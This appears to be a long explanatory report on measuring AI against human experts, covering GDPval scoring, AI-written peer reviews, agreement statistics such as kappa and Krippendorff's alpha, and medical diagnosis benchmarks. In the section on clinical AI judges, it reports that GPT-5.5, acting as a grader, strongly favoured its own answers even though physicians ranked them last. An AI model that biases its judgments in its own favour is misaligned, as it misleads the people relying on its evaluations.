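| Win-or-tie rate | (40 + 15) / 100 | 55% |

The model lost more comparisons than it won, even though its headline win-or-tie rate is 55%. The experts' rate is 60%, because ties count for both sides. With 15% of comparisons tied, the two sides would be level at 57.5%, each winning 42.5% of comparisons.

A win-or-tie rate is 100% minus the share of comparisons that the expert won. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% means that graders preferred the expert's work 52.4% of the time. GPT-5.5's 84.9% means that they preferred it 15.1% of the time, but that figure doesn't separate GPT-5.5's wins from its ties. For a buyer who wants work as good as an expert's at a lower price, a tie is a success, so the win-or-tie rate is the relevant measure. Showing that machines do better than experts also requires the rate of outright wins. Epoch AI, a research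 group that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard reports both rates.

### AI and human reviews of scholarly papers

Peer reviewers judge whether a paper's argument and evidence are sound and advise its authors on how to improve it. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared an AI model with human reviewers from rapidPeer, a service developed at Harvard that pays outside experts to comment on manuscripts before they are sent to a journal. The comparison covered 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their human review high or very high.

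Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, another company's model, then compared the AI and human reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review with web search won 132 of the 134 pairs, and that GPT-5.5's choice changed with the order in the other two.

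The human evidence is much smaller. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews and chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors didn't know an AI had written one review in each pair.

Those 30 judgments are not independent. A Chinese account of the study, 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), reports that one editor chose the AI review every time and that the editors agreed with each other 80% of the time. If all three judged the same ten pairs, as the agreement figure implies, a majority preferred the AI review for nine of the ten manuscripts. That is a clear preference, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. The editors' 87% agreement with GPT-5.5 adds little support for the automated judge, because GPT-5.5 almost always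 chose the AI review and the editors chose it 26 times out of 30.

The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism was clear and useful but not always whether it was true. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a further check in which GPT-5.5 had the full manuscripts and still chose the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs.

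King and Worthington also had an AI model compare the reviews' claims with the manuscripts. It marked a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer complained of a missing check that the paper reported. The model found the claim wrong in 152 of 956 assessments of human reviewers' claims (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 for Claude without web search (5.5%). People rechecked 90 of the verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the model had wrongly faulted Claude. This is better evidence of accuracy than the editors' preferences, but it doesn't show which reviewer found the problems that mattered most.

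King and Worthington cite one study that is less favourable to AI and another that supports their own result. In the first, a 2026 study by Rajakumar and colleagues of 119 articles in the journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the second, by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors at a cardiology journal compared reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing the source of each review. They rated reviews from three AI models above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

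In the *CMU Paper Reviewer* project, expert scientists judged each point in a set of reviews. On the full reviews, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. This is a demanding comparison because the top-rated reviewer is usually better than a typical one. King and Worthington tested a newer model, and most of their papers had only one human reviewer, so both results may be right.

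In *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, the sociologist Hendrik Erz (2026) objects that nearly all the papers in King and Worthington's study were quantitative, that a language model produced the list of qualities on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The last objection is serious because, in Collins's second test, physicists from neighbouring specialisms struggled to tell experts' answers from other people's. Erz still accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers.

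The study also tested only one part of a reviewer's job, helping authors revise. RapidPeer's reviewers don't have to decide whether a paper deserves publication. Turner thinks an accountable person should still make that decision, since it depends on what a field ought to read. King and Worthington didn't test whether AI could make it well, or measure whether the AI's advice led to better papers.

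### Length, polish and recognisable style

Graders may mistake a long, well-presented answer for a well-judged one, and GDPval gives some reason to worry about this. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI then changed its instructions to GPT-5, including telling it to inspect its files before submitting them. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Most of the instructions concerned presentation, and none gave GPT-5 more professional knowledge.

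Presentation is part of professional work. A client has reason to complain about slides with the text cut off, and an expert grader is right to mark them down. But a single ranking combines presentation with substance, so a model can make up for a weaker decision with a better layout. Separate scores for presentation and substance would show when this happens.

King and Worthington tested whether length or AI-like prose explained GPT-5.5's preference for the AI reviews, and neither did. When they kept only the 44 pairs of similar length, the AI review won all of them. They also had Claude rewrite the human reviews in its own style without changing the points they made. None of the rewritten reviews won, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87 out of 10. However, both checks used the AI judge, so they don't show what swayed the three editors.

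They also don't show whether graders reward coverage at the expense of judgment. The human reviews scored 2.95 out of 10 for their comments on figures and tables, compared with 7.57 for Claude's, largely because many human reviewers said nothing about them. RapidPeer had asked its reviewers to be comprehensive, so the low scores were fair here. In other settings, an expert who sees that a study's central comparison is invalid may reasonably ignore its charts. A grader who hasn't read the paper might prefer a review with 20 competent but less important comments to one that only points out the invalid comparison.

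Style can also undo the blinding by revealing the source. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who recognises a machine's work might mark it down out of distrust or up out of admiration, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

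Yu and colleagues avoided most of this problem because a prescription is a short list of drugs and doses that they could put into a standard format without losing anything. A slide deck or a legal memo is much harder to standardise, because its form is part of what the client is paying for. For work like this, researchers can ask graders to guess the source after each comparison and check whether their preferences differ when they guess correctly.

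### What an average score hides

GDPval's overall scores average over large differences between kinds of work. In the 2025 results, the best models came close to experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but all the models scored poorly in some other sectors. The models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks grew longer. Claude led on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides, while GPT-5 led on plain text. These differences by file type partly reflect occupation, because the jobs that require plain text differ from those that require slides.

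Scores for each occupation would better show whether AI matches experts in every field, but five tasks per occupation are too few to estimate them reliably. If a model did at least as well as the expert on three of an occupation's five tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from about 23% to 88%. Nine comparisons per task reduce the effect of a harsh or careless grader, but they don't make five tasks representative of a profession.

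The choice of occupations affects the average too. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that tasks shouldn't be chosen by share of GDP if the aim is to track the most capable models. Their benchmark covers fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and the best model scores only 12%. That score is not comparable with a win-or-tie rate, but it shows how easily a different selection of difficult work could change the impression GDPval gives. Their benchmark also deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance, so it can't show whether AI matches expert judgment in every field either.

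An average can also hide a rare disaster. A ranking shows which piece of work is better but not by how much, so a report that is slightly too brief and a report that recommends fraud both count as one loss. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. Most often, they called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of ratings, they disagreed with the original grader and thought GPT-5 had done better. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm.

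GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of its comparisons, so catastrophic losses made up no more than about 2% of all comparisons. An employer might accept that rate in draft marketing copy but not in drug doses. Experts make disastrous mistakes too, but the study did not rate the severity of theirs, so it can't show whether GPT-5 was more dangerous than they were. Its 220 tasks are also too few to rule out rarer disasters. A tester would need about 3,000 independent tasks without a disaster to be 95% confident that disasters happen less than once in 1,000 tasks.

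An employer can have an expert check every piece of the AI's work, but this uses up most of the time saved. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, who took 404 minutes on average. Checking its work took an expert another 109 minutes, and if the work fell short, the expert still had to do the task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that with one attempt per task, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. GPT-4o failed so often that the process took longer than an expert working alone.

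### Tasks that arrive fully specified

GDPval's requests state what the client wants and include the necessary files, and graders considered 89% of them well specified. This makes comparisons fairer, because the machine and the expert attempt the same assignment. But the person who wrote the request had already decided which problem to solve, which information was relevant and what the finished product should look like. In many professions, making those decisions requires a good deal of expert judgment.

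Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find figures in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

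GDPval also excludes work that requires extensive tacit knowledge (what an expert can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words), conversations with other people, or proprietary software. Its defenders can reply that well-specified tasks are still valuable and that many junior professionals spend their days on them. A high score is good evidence of how well AI does such tasks, but benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, test more of the job.

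## Measuring agreement where there is no answer key

Nobody can look up whether a research proposal deserved funding or whether a news report was neutral. For questions like these, researchers ask several experts to judge the same cases and measure how much they agree. They then check whether a machine agrees with the experts as much as the experts agree with each other. When OpenAI tested GDPval's automated grader, its agreement with the experts was 5 percentage points lower than the experts' agreement with each other.

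### Correcting agreement for chance

A raw percentage can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose two editors each accept 70% of manuscripts and reach the same verdict on 80% of them. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of manuscripts and both reject 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

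kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the editors accept. If each accepted 90% of manuscripts, they would agree on 82% by chance, and the same 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77% of papers, which gives a kappa of only 0.34.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to larger groups. It compares the disagreement among the experts with the disagreement expected if all their answers were shuffled at random among the cases. It works with any number of experts, even if some skipped some cases. On a rating scale, it can also treat a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5.

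Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can greatly change the result. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), physicians compared pairs of answers from AI tools on five qualities. Physicians who saw the same pair agreed 74% to 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.23 to 0.38 for four of the qualities and 0.09 for the fifth, how easily a reader could verify the answer.

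### The Alternative Annotator Test

The comparison between machine and experts needs a rule for deciding when the machine has done well enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed one that requires at least three human judges and about 50 to 100 cases. An annotator here is anyone who labels or rates cases. The test has six steps:

1. Leave one expert out.
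2. For each case, measure how closely the machine's answer matches the remaining experts' answers, and do the same for the expert who was left out.
3. Calculate the share of cases in which the machine matched the others at least as well as the left-out expert did, and the share in which the expert matched them at least as well as the machine did. Ties count towards both shares.
4. Subtract an allowance from the expert's share, because human judgments cost more. Calderon and colleagues used 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
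5. Test whether the machine's share is significantly larger than the expert's reduced share. If it is, the machine wins against that expert.
6. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The machine passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance can give the machine a win over an expert who did better. Suppose that over 100 cases the machine's share is 80% and the left-out expert's is 88%. An allowance of 0.2 lowers the expert's share to 68%, putting the machine 12 points ahead with a p-value of about 0.02. That is enough for a win if its results against the other experts are similar. With the crowd workers' allowance of 0.1, the machine would be only 2 points ahead and would not win. A pass therefore means that the machine is a good substitute for the price, though it may be a somewhat worse judge than the expert.

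Calderon and colleagues tested models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, but one of their findings fits the idea of fractionated expertise. On images of skin lesions, all the models passed the test for features involving colour but struggled with features involving shape, such as an irregular border.

The test requires the same people to judge all the cases, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human answers for each case, replaces one at random with the machine's answer, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. The machine passes if the data show that the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%. About 100 cases are often enough.

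Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets, while the two GPT-5.6 models passed on about half of the datasets they were tested on. The task mattered most, since with the standard prompt every model passed on restaurant reviews and none passed on four of the datasets. Some tasks that were clear to people were still hard for the models. In one of those four datasets, on loneliness, the human judges agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best-performing model cut it to 0.61. Many of the tasks needed no professional training, so the pass rates are only loosely relevant to experts.

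One set of photographs had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

The test stops being informative when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a machine that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2. The physicians' kappa for ease of verification was 0.09, so matching them on that quality would probably mean very little.

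### Four studies with conflicting results

*InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that helps AI models come up with ideas for AI research. To test whether AI judges could score such ideas, the paper compares their scores with those of three human experts, who rated 72 ideas on six qualities. The ideas covered 12 research areas and came from six systems, whose names the experts didn't see. On average, the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59. Astra agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other on every quality except soundness. The weakest of the five AI judges had a correlation of 0.43 with the experts.

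The 0.02 difference in Astra's favour could easily be due to chance. For a single quality scored on 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.72. Liu and colleagues also use Astra's judgments to show that their own system is better than its rivals, so they had a stake in finding Astra reliable.

Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a different design in *The Alien Space of Science*. They developed a way to generate unusual research ideas, had an automated system run experiments on some of them, and collected the AI-written reports. They then recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and relevant expertise. Each person compared one pair of reports, with five people per pair. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also matched the majority's choice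 on eight of the ten pairs.

Ten pairs are very few, and the 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may have agreed with the experts no better than they agreed with each other. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells tools for finding research ideas.

Feng and colleagues found much worse agreement in medicine. They took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, and collected answers from it and three general models. 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which tool had written which answer. The three general models then judged the same pairs.

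The physicians rated OpenEvidence highest on all five qualities, and the AI judges mostly did too. But the judges ranked the other tools differently from the physicians. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Averaged over the five qualities, it was 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5. So Gemini put 73% of the pairs of tools in the same order as the physicians, Claude 63% and GPT-5.5 40%. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had put last on every quality. Combining the judges didn't help, since their joint ranking had a tau of −0.067.

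These figures exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because tau counts all reversals equally. The physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally for accuracy, so an AI judge that reversed them was not making a serious mistake. A fairer standard would be how closely the rankings of two separate groups of physicians match. OpenEvidence also created and sent out the surveys, and about half of the physicians had accounts with it. Its victory therefore deserves some caution, though this wouldn't explain why GPT-5.5 favoured itself.

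*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, shows the clearest shortfall. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each proposal, four of them gave scores separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised the scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model is right if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher.

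To estimate how well a human would do, Baig and colleagues used the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the first researcher's discussion. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, only narrowly above chance, and the others were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models in *TASTE* could give a considered opinion. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 did little reasoning and had no web search. More time might well improve both scores, but the models were no worse off than the researchers and still did worse at predicting what other researchers would prefer.

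### What separates the successes from the failures

The results conflict partly because the human experts agreed with each other more in one study than in the other. In *TASTE*, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time before discussion and without filtering by confidence. A model choosing at random would have done almost as well as an expert on those judgments. Keeping only the clearest cases raised human agreement to 77% and showed how far behind the models were. The experts in Artiles and colleagues' study agreed 58% of the time, so GPT-5.5 had a much lower human rate to match.

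Six systems produced the ideas in the *InsightPro* study, and some wrote more detailed proposals than others. Liu and colleagues found that AI judges' average score for soundness rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 when their system wrote out the same ideas more fully. If human experts also reward detail, an AI judge can agree with them without being good at recognising a promising idea. One system wrote all the *TASTE* proposals, so an AI judge probably had fewer differences in detail to go by.

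Other failures came from identifiable biases, some of which may be easy to fix. In *TASTE*, changing the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. A tester can also avoid GPT-5.5's bias toward itself by never letting a model grade its own answers.

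Newer models are not always better judges. In the *InsightPro* study, models that were stronger overall agreed more with the experts, but on *TASTE*, models released after Fable 5, such as Claude Opus 5, scored lower than Fable 5. Showing the models examples of researchers' past preferences helped some but not others. Their explanations suggested that the models often used the examples to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked, rather than what made a proposal good.

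### Turning expert interviews into automated judges

If models can't reliably infer experts' standards from examples, experts can try to write the standards down. Goldfarb and colleagues took this approach to build automated judges of AI answers about the news. Their interviewers showed senior experts actual AI answers and asked what they had noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds. The interviews followed a method psychologists use to bring out tacit knowledge. The team then turned reasoning that recurred across experts into written standards, each with a rating scale and a space for the rater's reasons.

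A second, mostly different group of experts applied the standards to a set of answers. A senior expert settled individual disagreements. If raters kept disagreeing about the same standard, the team rewrote it. Some disagreements remained because reasonable experts held different views, and a larger group decided those, by majority vote if necessary. The team then stopped changing the standards and adjusted the automated judge until it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other, or stopped improving.

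On new cases, two experts applying the standards reached alphas of 0.83 and 0.69 on two measures of source quality, and 0.72 on neutrality. The automated judges had F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.97 on source quality, and 0.86 on neutrality. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. General models without the standards did much worse on source quality, and rewording their prompts didn't close the gap.

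The alphas and F1 scores can't show whether the judges equalled the experts, because F1 doesn't correct for chance. If 75% of the answers were neutral, a judge that called every answer neutral would also score 0.86. The comparison with general models is more useful because it suggests that the written standards made a difference. But all five authors work with Forum AI, which builds such judges. They argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, and the same concern applies when they evaluate their own judges. They also keep their test questions secret so that AI companies can't train for them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

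Even when the method works, the majority vote hides real differences between experts. The standards can include only what the experts said in the interviews, so an automated judge that follows them perfectly would still miss anything the experts noticed but never put into words.

### Why equalling one expert is not the ceiling

An AI judge that agrees with experts as much as they agree with each other can still fall well short of the best possible judge. Suppose each of Liu and colleagues' experts gave scores that combined a view they all shared with random noise of their own. Two experts' scores would then correlate at 0.57 because the shared view accounted for 57% of the variation in each expert's scores. A judge that scored by the shared view alone would correlate with each expert at the square root of 0.57, or about 0.75. Noise in the experts' own scores would prevent a higher correlation.

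GPT-6 Astra's 0.59 is far below that, and may even be below the level of a single expert. A fourth expert as good as the other three would correlate with each of them at 0.57, but with their average score at about 0.67, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Liu and colleagues describe the 0.59 as a correlation with "the human scores", which could mean either. Astra matched an expert if they compared it with each person separately and averaged the results, but not if they compared it with the three experts' average.

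A panel's average score is also more reliable than a single expert's. Under the same assumptions, one expert's scores correlate with the shared view at 0.75, and the average of three experts' scores at 0.89. A funder that replaced three reviewers with a machine as good as one of them would therefore get less reliable scores.

A calculation like the one for GDPval's graders makes GPT-5.5's result in the study of research reports look better. If two experts agree 58% of the time, each would choose the generally preferred report 70% of the time. A judge that always chose that report would therefore agree with individual experts 70% of the time. GPT-5.5 agreed with them 68% of the time, which may be close to the highest rate possible, although ten pairs are too few to establish that.

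Calderon and colleagues proved a general version of this point for their test. The best possible judge gives the experts' majority verdict when the answers are categories and their average when the answers are numbers. On every case, this judge would match the other experts at least as well as any individual expert does.

### Errors that experts share

Averaging experts' judgments removes noise but leaves any bias they share. Suppose a panel is unanimous on 100 cases and wrong on ten of them. A machine that gets all 100 right agrees with the panel on only 90, so it scores lower on agreement than a machine that copies the panel's mistakes. A machine that used the neonatal nurses' signs of infection before those signs were in the textbooks could have lost marks in the same way, for disagreeing with physicians who relied on the textbooks.

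Language models may be especially likely to share experts' mistakes because they learn from what experts have written. Omar and colleagues say that shared bias limits every test that relies on human judgments.

The test can also fail a machine that agrees with a correct minority of experts. Omar and colleagues simulated judges split into a larger and a smaller camp that disagreed about the right answers. A machine that followed the larger camp usually passed, while one that followed the smaller camp rarely did when the larger camp dominated. Researchers who know which camp each expert belongs to can run the test separately for each camp, but they can't tell from the results which camp is right.

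The difficulty is greatest when the aim is to find what experts have overlooked. Artiles and colleagues designed their system to propose sound ideas that researchers in the field are unlikely to think of. They supported their use of GPT-5.5 as a judge by showing that it agreed with people trained in that field. If those people tend to undervalue unfamiliar ideas, a judge that agrees with them will too. Artiles and colleagues recognise that the strongest evidence would be whether the ideas later prove productive, which could take years to learn.

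## Scoring judgment against what turned out to be true

The strongest reference standard for a judgment is an outcome, such as whether a biopsy showed cancer or whether a predicted war broke out. Outcomes don't depend on what experts think, so they can show that a machine is better than the best experts available. Measuring how often the machine agrees with those experts can't show this. But many decisions never produce an outcome that a tester can use.

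### Missing, late and altered outcomes

Testers often learn the truth only about the cases an expert chose to pursue. Suppose a physician sends 100 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy and finds 20 cancers, while 5 of the patients she sent home also have cancer. She has caught 20 of the 25 cancers. A machine that identifies 16 of her 20 and all 5 that she missed has caught 21. But if the hospital scores them only on the patients who had a biopsy, she gets 20 out of 20 and the machine gets 16. The machine looks worse even though it caught more cancers, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Lenders face the same difficulty, because they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

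Other outcomes become known too late to be much use. By the time anyone knows whether the research ideas from Artiles and colleagues' system were productive, nobody will be using the model they tested.

A decision can also change the outcome that testers use to judge it. Occasionally it makes a bad prediction come true, as with the typhoid physician. More often, a good decision prevents the event that would have shown it was right. Suppose physicians send every pneumonia patient who has asthma straight to intensive care, and few of them die. A model trained on the death records would predict that asthma makes pneumonia less dangerous, and its predictions would fit those records well. But if a hospital used those predictions to send such patients home, some would die for lack of intensive care.

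The cleanest remedy is to choose at random whether the expert or the machine decides each case, then compare how the patients fare. The medical studies below instead compare the machine's diagnosis with one established later. This is a reasonable compromise because treatment affects a patient's chance of survival much more than it affects which disease the patient had.

### Microsoft's step-by-step diagnosis test

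In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a test of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

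*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs. Either can then ask questions and order specific tests before giving one final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. It refuses vague requests and doesn't interpret results.

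Physicians and AI systems often asked for tests that the real patient never had. At first the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the test had played no part in the real diagnosis. Nori and colleagues then had the gatekeeper invent a realistic result that fitted the rest of the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies objected to only eight and judged that none gave away the diagnosis. However, the invented results reflect how a language model describes a disease, which may be closer to how another language model would describe it than to how a physician would.

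A second language model marked the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the one in the journal. A diagnosis counted as correct if it scored 4 or above, meaning that any error was small and would leave treatment largely unchanged. Physicians also marked a sample, and their marks agreed well with the automated ones (kappa was 0.70 on the AI system's diagnoses and 0.87 on the human ones). In four of the five disagreements, the physicians thought the automated mark was too strict.

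The test also measured what each diagnosis would cost, because a system that orders every scan could find rare diseases without much judgment. Each round of questions counted as a $300 visit. Another model converted each test order into a standard American billing code and looked up its price in a large health system's 2023 price list. These prices leave out the patient's discomfort, the risk of a biopsy and the wait for results.

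MAI-DxO has one language model play five physicians. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks the others' work. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a patient from the *Science* paper who had been falling, bruising easily and losing teeth for months. GPT-5 working alone concentrated on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO connected the patient's bleeding gums with a stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit. It ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

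Better questions can save money too. In one case from the earlier version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, pursued an antibiotic as the cause, ordered $3,431 of tests, including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO, running on the same model, asked the patient about hand sanitizer and got it right for $795. Over all the cases, o3 alone was right 78.6% of the time at an average cost of $7,850, while a budget-conscious version of MAI-DxO was right 79.9% of the time for about $2,400. The physicians spent $2,963. The five roles therefore added little to o3's accuracy but cut testing costs by more than two-thirds.

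### How the physicians were restricted

The 21 physicians in the earlier version came from the United States and Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not consult colleagues, textbooks or language models, and they could not use search engines because a search might have turned up the published answer. They averaged under 12 minutes a case and got 19.9% right, and the best of them got 41%.

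Physicians don't work like this, so the comparison in *Science* is fairer. References raised the generalists' score from 22% to 36%, still 47 points below the AI's.

The choice of generalists probably matters more. A family doctor who suspected a rare cancer would refer the patient to an oncologist instead of trying to complete the diagnosis alone. Nori and colleagues accept this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team. They tested it only against individual physicians, so we don't yet know whether MAI-DxO could replace a hospital's specialists on hard cases.

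### Puzzle cases and ordinary patients

The journal chooses cases that are difficult and instructive, so none of the patients is healthy or has a trivial complaint. A system that always suspects an exotic disease would do well on these cases and badly in a clinic. If one patient in 1,000 had a disease and the system wrongly suspected it in 5% of the others, it would raise about 50 false alarms for each real case. Nori and colleagues say they could not measure false alarms.

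The published study adds a set of more typical emergency cases. The benchmark also includes cases from anonymised hospital records, according to Nori, Daswani and colleagues' page *SDBench*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% on the emergency cases and physicians scored 47%. MAI-DxO's lead fell from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better.

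Two studies of older models found even smaller gaps. *Performance evaluation of large language models* compared five models with 15 junior emergency physicians on 154 patients from a Chinese hospital. The physicians were right in 77.5% of cases, GPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86%, and DeepSeek-V3 in 90%. In *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians*, experts diagnosed 92% of cases correctly and three versions of ChatGPT between 97% and 99%, but the researchers did not consider this clear evidence that the models were better. When physicians are right in 90% of cases, a model can beat them by at most ten percentage points. The 47-point lead on puzzle cases is real, but ordinary patients would gain less than it suggests.

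### A reasoning model in the emergency department

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested a preview of OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasons at length before answering. *Science* published the latest version of the paper on April 30, 2026, under a title without the word "superhuman".

The model and two experienced physicians each listed possible diagnoses for real emergency patients. Two other physicians then judged the lists without knowing who had written them. Reason's *AI Is Already Beating Human Doctors in Medical Tests* (2026) reports that at triage, when a patient has just arrived and the staff know least, the model named the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two physicians.

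Those percentages are 51, 42 and 38 of 76 patients. With so few patients, the 95% interval for the model's score runs from about 56% to 77%, so its lead over the better physician could be small. Two physicians are also too few to represent the profession. Still, the study used real patients and hid the source of each diagnosis, and o1 is now far behind the best models.

The same paper again shows how much the choice of cases matters. On published case studies, o1's list included the right diagnosis 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians. That gap is roughly three to four times as wide as the one at triage.

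The model worked from text alone, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out, whereas a physician at the bedside can also look and listen. Another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, was less favourable. According to M3 Global Research, the models in that study tended to settle on a diagnosis too early, when several were still possible, and Rao and colleagues thought them unready to decide alone. Microsoft's team saw the same fault in models working without the role that argues against the leading diagnosis, so it may be fairly easy to correct.

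### The dispute with the American Medical Association

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla drew a much stronger conclusion from research like this. In a 2026 paper in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, they reviewed hundreds of studies and argued that in the cognitive parts of medicine, AI working alone will probably give better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. They said AI already surpasses physicians at five basic tasks, including questioning patients, making diagnoses and managing chronic disease, and that the gap will widen because AI is improving quickly.

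The association's chief executive, John Whyte, disputed this. *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026) reports two of his objections: some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, and some contradicted the paper's conclusion, such as a *Nature* article that found most patients struggled to get the expertise they needed from a chatbot. Whyte sees a use for AI within a care plan led by a physician.

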